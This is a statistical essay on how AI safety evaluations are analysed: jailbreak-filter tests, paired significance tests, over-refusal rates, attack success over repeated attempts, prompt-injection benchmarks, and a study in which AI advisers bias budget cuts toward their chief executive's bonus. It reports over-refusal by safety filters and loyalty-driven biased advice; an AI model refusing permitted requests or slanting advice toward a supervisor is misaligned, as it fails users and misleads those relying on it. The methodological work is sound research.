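Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of two filters on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Both are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. That is an absolute drop of 81.6 percentage points, a relative drop of 94.9 per cent and a 19.5-fold reduction.

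The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), reports the result for a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used attack techniques absent from the filters' training. With either count, the 95 per cent interval around the relative drop is about one percentage point wide, provided the attempts are independent.

The baseline is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a version of the model without safety training. They also replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers against an earlier, stricter set of filters. About 14 per cent of these succeeded without filters, 2 per cent with the input filter and 0.5 per cent with both. The relative drop, 96 per cent, is almost the same as in the synthetic test, but the absolute drop is only 13.5 percentage points.

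The filters also block some harmless requests. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic called this increase not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that uses less compute. A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a production refusal rate of 0.073 per cent for the last-generation system they tested, and from that baseline the drop is only 32 per cent. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, at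 0.038 and 0.036 per cent.

Human attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the successor in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last-generation system. The rate fell by 73 per cent, but the confidence interval, calculated on the log scale, runs from a 97 per cent drop to a doubling. Pairing attempts cannot narrow this interval, because people adapt their attacks to the system they are attacking, so an attempt on one system has no counterpart on the other.

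### McNemar's test

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 harmful prompts to a model, adds a safety measure and sends the same 400 again. Harmful answers fall from 20 to 10. If the evaluator treats the two runs as independent samples, the confidence interval for the 50 per cent relative drop runs from a 76 per cent drop to a 5 per cent rise, which includes the possibility of no change.

The totals of 20 failures before the filter and 10 after don't show how many prompts failed both times. If 9 prompts failed both times, then 11 stopped failing and only 1 started. If none failed both times, then 20 stopped failing and 10 started, which looks much more like a model whose answers vary from run to run.

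McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose result changed. Let b be the number that failed only before the measure and c the number that failed only after it. If the measure made no difference, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, gives the exact version of the test, in which C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m:

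p = 2 × [ C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, min(b, c)) ] × (1/2)^(b+c)

With a split of 11 to 1, the chance of at most one head in 12 tosses is (1 + 12)/4,096. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 0.006. With a split of 20 to 10, p is 0.10. The same totals are strong evidence of improvement with the first split and weak evidence with the second.

Only changed prompts count, so a test with hundreds of prompts can still be very small. With five changes, p cannot fall below 0.0625 even if all are improvements. In one set of 114 comparisons in *Lost in the Request*, the median number of changed items was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than 10. *Lost in the Request* warns that the bootstrap is overconfident when so few items change. For example, if 4 of 400 prompts stop failing and none start, a resample of 400 misses all four about 1.8 per cent of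 the time, which gives a bootstrap p-value of 0.036, compared with 0.125 from the exact test.

### An interval for the paired ratio

A confidence interval for the rate ratio shows how large the drop might be, which the p-value does not. The log-scale formula for this interval assumes independent samples, so it needs a correction when both rates come from the same prompts. A prompt set that happens to contain many difficult requests raises both failure rates, and this shared error partly cancels in the ratio.

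Let x₁ and x₂ be the failures before and after, n the number of prompts, and a the number that failed both times. The covariance of the two log rates, which measures their shared error, is about a/(x₁x₂) − 1/n. Subtracting twice this amount from the earlier formula, 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ − 2/n, removes every term in n:

squared standard error of the paired log ratio = (x₁ + x₂ − 2a) / (x₁x₂) = (b + c) / (x₁x₂)

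The last step holds because b = x₁ − a and c = x₂ − a. If 9 prompts fail both times, the variance is 12/(20 × 10) = 0.06, and the standard error is its square root, 0.245. The interval for the rate ratio of 0.5 is 0.31 to 0.81, so the interval for the relative drop is 19 to 69 per cent.

| Prompts failing both times | Stopped failing (b) | Started failing (c) | Exact McNemar p | 95% interval for the relative drop |
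|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 22% to 68% |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 19% to 69% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 | 7% to 73% |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 | −7% to 77% |

Miller recommends a paired analysis of the absolute difference when two models answer the same questions. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then computes the standard error of the average difference. In the example with 9 shared failures, the drop of 2.5 points has a paired interval of 0.8 to 4.2 points and an unpaired interval of −0.1 to 5.1 points.

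Miller calls this gain "free", because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In one of Miller's examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. Miller puts the reduction in variance at a third, but the formula gives a half. With the variance halved, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 730 questions instead of the 969 that Miller calculates.

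Miller also asks developers to publish paired standard errors and the correlations between scores. For yes-or-no results, they could simply publish the number of prompts that failed both times. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies.

The missing number matters little for Anthropic's main result. If all 440 attacks that got past the filters would also have worked without them, the paired standard error of the log ratio is 0.0464, compared with 0.0468 for independent samples. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of attacks that still succeeded, and pairing does little to reduce it. Pairing helps most when a change is modest and most failures persist.

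### Prompts that belong together

A greater concern for the main result is that all the attacks targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Some questions are much harder to get answered than others. In an earlier contest with ten different questions, Sharma and colleagues received only four successful reports for the hardest question and more than 30 for the easiest. If the 10,000 prompts comprised 1,000 attacks on each question, an intra-cluster correlation of just 0.05 would give a design effect of about 51, widening the interval for the fold reduction from 18–21 to roughly 10–37. The filters would still have a large effect, but the estimate would be too imprecise to justify the second digit of "19.5-fold".

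Miller's clustered standard error estimates this effect from the data instead of assuming a correlation. For a paired comparison, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each prompt, subtract the result after the measure from the result before it. With failures coded as 1, the difference is 1, 0 or −1.
2. Subtract the average difference from each of these values.
3. Add up the resulting deviations within each cluster and square each cluster's total.
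4. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so it is larger when prompts in the same cluster change in the same direction. Suppose the 400 prompts were 80 requests in five wordings each, and the 11 improvements were all five wordings of two requests and one wording of a third, while the single new failure belonged to a fourth. The standard error of the 2.5-point drop would be 1.8 points instead of 0.9, and its interval would run from −1.0 to 6.0. McNemar's p-value of 0.006 would be much too low, because the test treats the 12 changed results as independent coin tosses when only four requests changed.

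Miller found that clustered standard errors were up to three times as large as ordinary ones in evaluations of Anthropic's models. The largest gap came from a reading test with many questions about each passage. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the clustered errors were 1.9 times as large.

For a ratio, bootstrapping whole clusters is usually simpler than using a formula, as long as the analyst keeps each prompt's before and after results together. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study with three paired runs of each test scene, relies on intervals from resampling whole scenes. It treats McNemar's p-values as secondary because the test assumes the repeated runs are independent.

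*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) used both methods to study whether medical AI agents look up patients' identities unnecessarily. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed 5,188 lookups from the records of 100 synthetic patients. The researchers then ran several gates, which approve or block each lookup, on the same proposals. DeepSeek wrongly blocked 1.25 per cent of the 3,832 necessary lookups when it checked its own proposals, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly blocked 0.57 per cent. Resampling whole patients 2,000 times gave an interval of 0.29 to 1.10 percentage points for the difference.

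DeepSeek also wrongly allowed 12 of 1,356 unnecessary lookups, while Claude allowed none. All 12 disagreements went the same way, so the exact McNemar p-value is about 0.0005. But all 12 came from just one of the five wordings of the request, an instruction to ignore privacy rules. Resampling patients shows how much the result might vary with other patients, but not with other attacks, which probably matter more for a security measure. Five wordings are too few for any resampling method to estimate the variation across attacks well.

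Using many questions does not remove the problem. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In nearly every resample, the benchmark was still too small to separate five or six of the nine pairs after a correction for clustering by subject.

### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

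Anthropic's error bars treat the guarded and unguarded systems as separate samples, although both were tested on the same conversations. Its conclusion about refusals may depend on this choice. Suppose the unguarded model refused 1 per cent of the 5,000 conversations, or 50, and the guarded one refused 69. Compared as separate samples, these counts give p = 0.08, which is not significant.

A filter applied to an answer the model has already written can only add refusals. Sharma and colleagues used this procedure on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations. The model itself had refused 3.6 per cent of them, and the filters blocked a further 3.4 per cent. If the researchers did the same with the 5,000 conversations, 19 changed from answered to refused and none changed back, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of about 0.000004. If they generated new answers instead, some of the original 50 refusals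 could have disappeared by chance. But even if 30 had disappeared and 49 new ones had appeared, p would be about 0.04.

A non-significant result is reassuring only if the study was likely to detect an increase large enough to matter. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a true effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 to pass the significance threshold and 0.84 to do so 80 per cent of the time. Miller's formulas for planning evaluations use the same rule. With separate samples and a baseline refusal rate of 1 per cent, the smallest rise that 5,000 conversations could reliably detect is 0.64 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds more refusals. A true rise of 0.38 points would have had only a 42 per cent chance of producing a significant result.

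The table compares the two analyses of a rise from 50 to 69 refusals. The paired column assumes that the filters only add refusals.

| | Separate samples | Same conversations, paired |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.08 | 0.000004 |
| 95% interval for the rise, in points | −0.04 to 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Smallest rise detectable with 80% power, in points | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Either interval is more useful than "no significant increase". The unpaired interval puts the estimated rise in refusals at 0.38 points, with a rise of up to 0.8 points compatible with the data. The paired interval shows that refusals rose, but probably by less than 0.6 points.

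*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It optimised a safety instruction for a small Gemma model and describes one version as reducing successful attacks with "neutral" over-refusal, meaning no change in refusals of harmless requests. The estimated change was −0.82 percentage points, but the interval ran from −9.58 to +7.94, so these refusals could have risen by two-fifths from their baseline of about 20 per cent. The interval reflects only variation between five runs of the same test prompts, so it does not include uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

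An evaluator needs a different test to show that refusals did not rise by much. For an equivalence test, the evaluator should choose a margin, the largest acceptable change, before seeing the data. At the usual 5 per cent level, the test succeeds if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin in both directions. Only an increase in refusals is a concern, so the evaluator can instead use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the interval's upper limit is below the margin.

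When Sharma and colleagues set the filters' thresholds, they allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 points on a separate set of multi-turn conversations, which makes 0.5 points a natural margin. Neither analysis of the 5,000 conversations would show that the rise is below that margin, because the upper limits are 0.74 points for separate samples and 0.56 for pairs. Both analyses would show that it is below 1 point. If the true rise is 0.38 points, an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is below 0.5 would take about 20,000 paired conversations.

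In a small or noisy study, it is easy to find "no significant increase" in refusals but hard to show that any increase is small. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* therefore reports "null" and "equivalence" verdicts separately. Correcting for the number of comparisons would widen its intervals, which would not change the null verdicts but could overturn the equivalence verdicts.

Even when the average increase in refusals is tightly bounded, the increase can be large for some users. The filters nearly doubled the refusal rate on the chemistry conversations, from 3.6 to 7.0 per cent. They also wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science.

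## Attack success when the attacker may try many times

Anthropic's filter test, which showed a fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent, counted each jailbreak prompt once. A real attacker who fails can try again, and even the same prompt may work the second time. Many evaluations therefore allow several attempts at each harmful request and count the request as broken if any attempt succeeds. The attack success rate is then the share of requests broken, which rises with the number of attempts allowed. The relative drop from a defence also depends on that number.

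### The ceiling effect

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to a defence that cuts p from 10 to 1 per cent.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the defence | Success with the defence | Relative drop | Absolute drop, in points |
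|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 85.3% | 55.6 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% | 36.6% | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.004 |

The defence is equally good in every row, with a per-attempt rate ratio of 0.1. The relative drop shrinks because of a ceiling effect. Without the defence, the chance of success exceeds 99 per cent within 50 attempts and can barely rise further, while the chance with the defence keeps rising. Well below the ceiling, the chance of success within k attempts is roughly k times the per-attempt rate, so k cancels out of the ratio and the relative drop falls by only five points over the first ten attempts.

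The absolute drop also varies with the number of attempts, growing to about 71 points at 25 attempts and then shrinking towards zero. By contrast, the defence multiplies the number of attempts needed for any given chance of success by about 10.5. An even chance, for example, takes 7 attempts without the defence and 69 with it.

Which row matters depends on how the harm adds up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Its example is an email sent to a thousand inboxes, each read by an agent. If 10 per cent of attempts succeed, about 100 agents would obey the email, and if 1 per cent succeed, about 10 would. Each is a separate victim, so the damage falls by 90 per cent, the same as the drop in the single-attempt success rate. But if someone makes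 a thousand attempts to extract one dangerous set of instructions, they need only one success, and the defence only delays it.

### When some requests are harder than others

The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. In practice, the easy requests succeed within the first few attempts and the hard ones remain, so the success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where a tenth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 10 per cent however many attempts the attacker makes.

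Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, represent these differences with a beta distribution. Here it describes how the success probability varies from request to request. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero. Averaging the chance of N failures over all requests gives, for large N,

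share of requests still unbroken ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^α, which is about 2 when α is 0.3. If half the requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, a quarter would still be unbroken after 1,000. Had all requests been equally hard, only one in a thousand would be. Feng and colleagues remark at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

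A relative drop can depend more on how difficulty varies across requests than on the single-attempt success rates. Suppose success probabilities before a defence follow Beta(0.4, 3.6), with a mean of 10 per cent. One defence cuts the success probability of every request roughly tenfold, giving Beta(0.4, 39.6). Another blocks most requests almost completely but leaves a few open, giving Beta(0.04, 3.96). Both reduce the mean to 1 per cent. The table compares their relative drops with those from the equal-difficulty formula.

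| Attempts allowed | All requests equally hard | Defence makes every request harder | Defence shuts most requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| 100 | 37% | 47% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 19% | 77% |

An evaluator who tries each request once cannot tell these cases apart. After 1,000 attempts per request, an attacker would have broken 73 per cent of requests under the defence that makes every request harder to break, but 20 per cent under the one that blocks most requests on every attempt.

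### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making a thousand attempts at every request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues used the beta model to extrapolate from smaller tests, a method they call SABER. They ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench and two graders. For each of the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate.

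The simpler baseline method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to predict the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the predicted chance is zero however large k is. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of producing none in 1,000. The baseline's predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and nearly all the errors were underestimates.

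SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each request, then extends the curve from the rate measured at n attempts:

predicted success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − success within n attempts) × (n/N)^α

SABER's average error was 1.66 points, and its largest was about 6. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the measured rate was 75.2 per cent, while SABER predicted 74.3 and the simple method predicted 63.4. SABER stayed fairly accurate with less data. Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request, and 2.9 with only 40 requests.

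These are good results, but they come mostly from models on which the attacks nearly always succeed. Ten of the 12 measured success rates were above 87 per cent, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points. The errors look larger as a proportion of the requests for which every attempt failed. In one case, 7.4 per cent of requests were still unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, while SABER predicted 10.6 per cent. The tests also don't show how well SABER works on a strongly defended model with a success rate of a few per cent, or against attackers who learn from each failure, since SABER assumes that attempts are independent.

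Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and the rule for combining attempts. A comparison needs conceptual coherence, meaning that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that the measured rates reflect those probabilities accurately. Their medical analogy is a trial that compares two-year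 survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Neither more patients nor a confidence interval around the difference would fix that mismatch.

Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which one succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and the other on 31 per cent. The first attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had only one. If a single response had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful answer 98 per cent of the time. Even a 0.1 per cent chance would give a success rate of 32 per cent, slightly above the second attack's. The two published figures therefore cannot show which attack is more effective per attempt.

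To find out what had driven the high figure, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of single responses judged harmful stayed near 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures changed how the chance of success was spread across requests. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance on each attempt becomes a large one over 49 attempts.

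They then took 160 requests from a benchmark of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of requests. The best jailbreak in the benchmark had scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 attempts, while the benchmark's baseline of one unaltered attempt had scored 31 per cent. The jailbreak looks 2.8 times as successful as the single attempt but only 1.06 times as successful as repeating the unaltered request. The second ratio is rough because the graders differed, but it is the fairer comparison.

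Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of repetition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and a grader model judged none of the answers harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, the same grader found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50. If all the requests were equally hard, each attempt would succeed 0.7 per cent of the time, and a single pass through the 50 requests would produce no successes 71 per cent of the time.

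A comparison of attack success rates can be invalid even when both sides get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Grader errors can also distort the comparison. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The grader gives more false alarms on one system and misses more harmful answers on the other, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 per cent. A developer could then report a 23 per cent relative drop between two equally vulnerable systems.

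Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm just as they raise the chance of a real success. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. In the experiment with 100 repeats, Nguyen and colleagues also used a crude check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. With this check, the measured attack success rate was 100 per cent instead of 50.

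One reply to these criticisms is that standardised attack sets still allow limited comparisons. HarmBench and the similar JailbreakBench supply shared requests and evaluation tools. If two models face the same attacks with the same number of attempts, their success rates can be used to compare how well they resist that set under those conditions. This satisfies conceptual coherence, though the grader must still be about equally accurate on both models. The comparison also provides little information about attackers who adapt to the defence.

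Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, favour more standardisation but show that it has to cover many details. The success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71 to 85 per cent depending on reasonable implementation choices, such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. Many researchers avoid the shared tools because they find them inflexible or unreliable. Standardising the requests alone is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on one model with the same 50 requests, and changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned a 32-point lead for one attack into a 50-point lead for the other.

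### Reruns of the same attack

Even a fully specified test can produce a different result when repeated. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They graded each attack repeatedly and counted it as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The best attack's success rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The decline disappeared when the grader's temperature was set to zero, so it came from randomness in the grader and not in the model under attack.

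Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single-verdict rates are inflated. That is right for borderline answers that happened to get a harmful verdict, but requiring repeated checks to agree unanimously misses some answers that really are harmful. If the grader recognises a harmful answer 90 per cent of the time, that answer would be judged harmful in all ten of ten independent checks only 35 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity is useful for testing whether a result is repeatable, but it is a poor measure of risk when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

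Changing the random seed of the attack moved most success rates by up to 20 percentage points. One configuration varied by 50 points, but it was tested on only ten prompts, so each changed result moved the rate by 10 points. Swings this large can greatly change a relative drop. If the baseline is 70 per cent and the new rate is 10 per cent on one run and 30 per cent on another, the relative drop is 86 per cent on the first run and 57 per cent on the second. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

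The ranking of the attacks stayed the same under stricter grading and different seeds. Feng and Nguyen found reversals when they gave the attacker more or fewer chances, whereas Monteuuis and colleagues mainly varied how strictly and how often they graded the results, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, give some prompt-injection results by number of attempts. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. The safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent, a relative drop of 27 per cent and an absolute drop of 21.5 points.

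The effect of the safeguards on a single attempt has to be measured in a single-attempt test, because the scenarios differ too much in difficulty to calculate it from these figures. If every scenario were equally hard, success rates within 200 attempts of 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them would imply 0.77 and 0.42 per cent per attempt, a relative drop of 45 per cent. But the measured single-attempt rate without safeguards was 17.8 per cent, 23 times the implied rate. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, equally hard scenarios would have reached 79 per cent after eight attempts. Without safeguards, attacks evidently succeeded almost at once in some scenarios, but failed on all 200 attempts in about a fifth of them.

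Rates for newer models are much further from the ceiling. The Decoder reports that on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. That is a relative drop of 64 per cent, a 2.75-fold reduction and an absolute drop of 3.5 points. The equal-difficulty formula gives a relative drop of 58 per cent at 150 attempts, but only 13 per cent at 1,500. The relative drop could shrink considerably less if the scenarios differ in difficulty as much as they did for Opus 4.6.

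The choice of comparison model makes a larger difference here than a tenfold increase in attempts. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6 and 2.8 per cent on the same benchmark. Opus 5's relative drop is 23 per cent against Mythos 5 and 29 per cent against Fable 5, instead of 64 per cent.

The benchmark also has only 37 scenarios, according to Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1. One scenario is 2.7 per cent of that total, so a rate of 2.0 per cent must be an average over smaller units, such as many attacks on each scenario. With attacks clustered in so few scenarios, the interval around the 64 per cent could be wide even if Gray Swan ran thousands of attacks.

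In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, so the relative drop from any earlier model with a non-zero rate is 100 per cent. But by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, and that limit applies only to attackers who get no more attempts than the testers allowed.

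## Percentages of an effect removed, when the effect itself is small

Some safety results divide one effect by another, rather than one rate by another as in the earlier ratios. An effect is a difference, such as how much more often a model misbehaves when it has a motive. A fix that shrinks the effect from 8 points to 6 removes 25 per cent of it. Unlike a rate, an effect can be negative, so measurement error can easily make a small positive effect appear zero or negative. The percentage removed can then take almost any value if that effect is the denominator.

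### Loyalty to the boss

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether AI models favour the person they report to. Eight models from eight companies advised a fictional firm whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. Standing instructions told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Projected income either cleared the target by $40,000 or missed it by $30,000. Each model recommended how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Cutting research or marketing would secure the bonus. The equipment served as a placebo, because buying it would not affect operating income. Running every combination 40 times required 5,760 trials, of which 5,757 succeeded.

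The outcome was the share of the budget that the model recommended cutting. For models reporting to the chief executive, this share was 8.1 percentage points higher when the bonus was at stake, an increase that So and Imas call the stakes effect. Some of it could be a reasonable response to an income shortfall, so they subtracted the 4.3-point stakes effect for models reporting to the auditor. The remaining 3.8 points are their estimate of the bias due to loyalty. The placebo showed no detectable effect.

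The loyalty effect is much less certain than the stakes effect, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 8.6 points. A follow-up on four of the models gives stronger evidence for the loyalty effect. The stakes effect was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive, and the 90 per cent interval for the gap, 2.6 to 13.4 points, excludes zero. Loyalty therefore probably biases these models, but the size of that bias is too uncertain to make a good denominator.

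So and Imas also tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence to the instructions. One version required the model to identify conflicts of interest before making its recommendation. In three models that had shown the bias, this removed 33 per cent of the stakes effect and 75 per cent of the loyalty effect. The 90 per cent intervals, reported in an appendix, are about −20 to 66 per cent and −90 to 256 per cent. The second interval is wide enough that the instruction could have nearly doubled the loyalty effect or reversed it, leaving a bias about one and a half times as large in the opposite direction.

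Both percentages describe the same drop of 4.3 points, because So and Imas used the same auditor figure before and after, and it cancels out. The percentages differ only because the stakes effect started at about 13 points and the loyalty effect at 5.7. These starting values are larger than 8.1 and 3.8 because they cover only the three models. The table adds the results for all four models still available for the follow-up, and for a blunter instruction that called the bonus a conflict and said it must not influence the recommendation.

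| Added instruction | Share of stakes effect removed (90% interval) | Share of loyalty effect removed (90% interval) | Absolute reduction, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify conflicts, 3 models | 33% (−20 to 66) | 75% (−90 to 256) | 4.3 (−1.8 to 10.4) |
| Identify conflicts, 4 models | 25% (−42 to 67) | 64% (−207 to 348) | 2.4 (−3.0 to 7.8) |
| Ignore the bonus, 4 models | 81% | about 200%, by the same arithmetic | 7.8 (3.7 to 11.8) |

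So and Imas prefer the absolute reductions because the ratios become extreme when the baseline effect comes close to zero in some bootstrap resamples. The absolute figures also make it easier to see that the instruction to ignore the bonus worked, while the request to identify conflicts may have done nothing. "About 200 per cent" is correct, since the reduction of 7.8 points was twice the loyalty effect of just under 4 points, but it seems of little use to a reader.

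A bad baseline also distorts subtraction. The three-model comparison left out OpenAI's o4-mini because that model had shown no stakes effect in the main study, and the comparison took its baseline from the same study. Models selected for high scores tend to have scored high partly by chance, so some decline on retesting is likely even if the instruction does nothing. In the July follow-up, o4-mini had a stakes effect of 7.9 points, compared with −0.4 in April. The average for the four models was 12.2 points in July and 9.7 in April. With the July baseline, the reduction from identifying conflicts would double from 2.4 to 4.9 points, and the share removed would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. The share removed by the instruction to ignore the bonus would barely change, from 81 to 84 per cent.

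### Why small denominators produce extreme ratios

Suppose that X is the measured reduction and Y the measured baseline effect, each with a bell-shaped error. For the ratio X/Y to exceed some large value t, in either direction, Y must land within |X|/t of zero. If f(0) is the height of Y's probability curve at zero, the chance of this is roughly

2 × |X| × f(0) / t

Doubling t therefore only halves the chance. With a bell curve, by contrast, an error of more than four standard errors is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. The ratio's distribution is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean or variance, because the rare, enormous values contribute too much to the sum. A standard error for such a ratio is meaningless, and averaging more simulated ratios never produces a stable answer.

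The percentage can also have the wrong sign. If the baseline effect is slightly negative by chance, a real reduction becomes a large negative percentage. If the effect instead increases, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so a change for the worse looks like a success.

The fewer standard errors the denominator is from zero, the more often a bootstrap resample will give a baseline of zero or less. The intervals and sample sizes published by So and Imas imply a standard error of about 3.4 points for the three-model loyalty effect of 5.7 points, if recommendations varied equally in every condition. The effect is then 1.7 standard errors from zero, so about one resample in 20 would give a baseline of zero or less.

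### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method, published in 1954, avoids dividing by the uncertain effect. Like Wilson's method for a single rate, it tests every candidate value and keeps those that fit the data. If r is the true ratio, then X − rY should be zero apart from error. The variance of this quantity is V_X − 2rC + r²V_Y, where V_X and V_Y are the squared standard errors of X and Y, and C is their covariance. The method keeps every r for which

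(X − rY)² ≤ z² (V_X − 2rC + r²V_Y)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Expanding both sides and collecting the terms gives a quadratic inequality:

(Y² − z²V_Y) r² − 2(XY − z²C) r + (X² − z²V_X) ≤ 0

If the first bracket is positive, Y lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the accepted ratios are those between the two roots. If it is negative, the data are consistent with a denominator of zero, and the accepted set is unbounded, containing either all real numbers or all those outside a finite gap.

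With the rough figures for So and Imas's three models and z = 1.645 (90 per cent confidence), the method gives a range of −17 to 70 per cent for the share of the stakes effect removed, close to the published −20 to 66. For the loyalty effect, the lower limit is about −90 per cent, also close to the published one, but the upper limit is around 1,000 per cent instead of 256. Rounding in the published figures alone could move that upper limit by hundreds of percentage points. At 95 per cent confidence, the confidence set includes every possible percentage.

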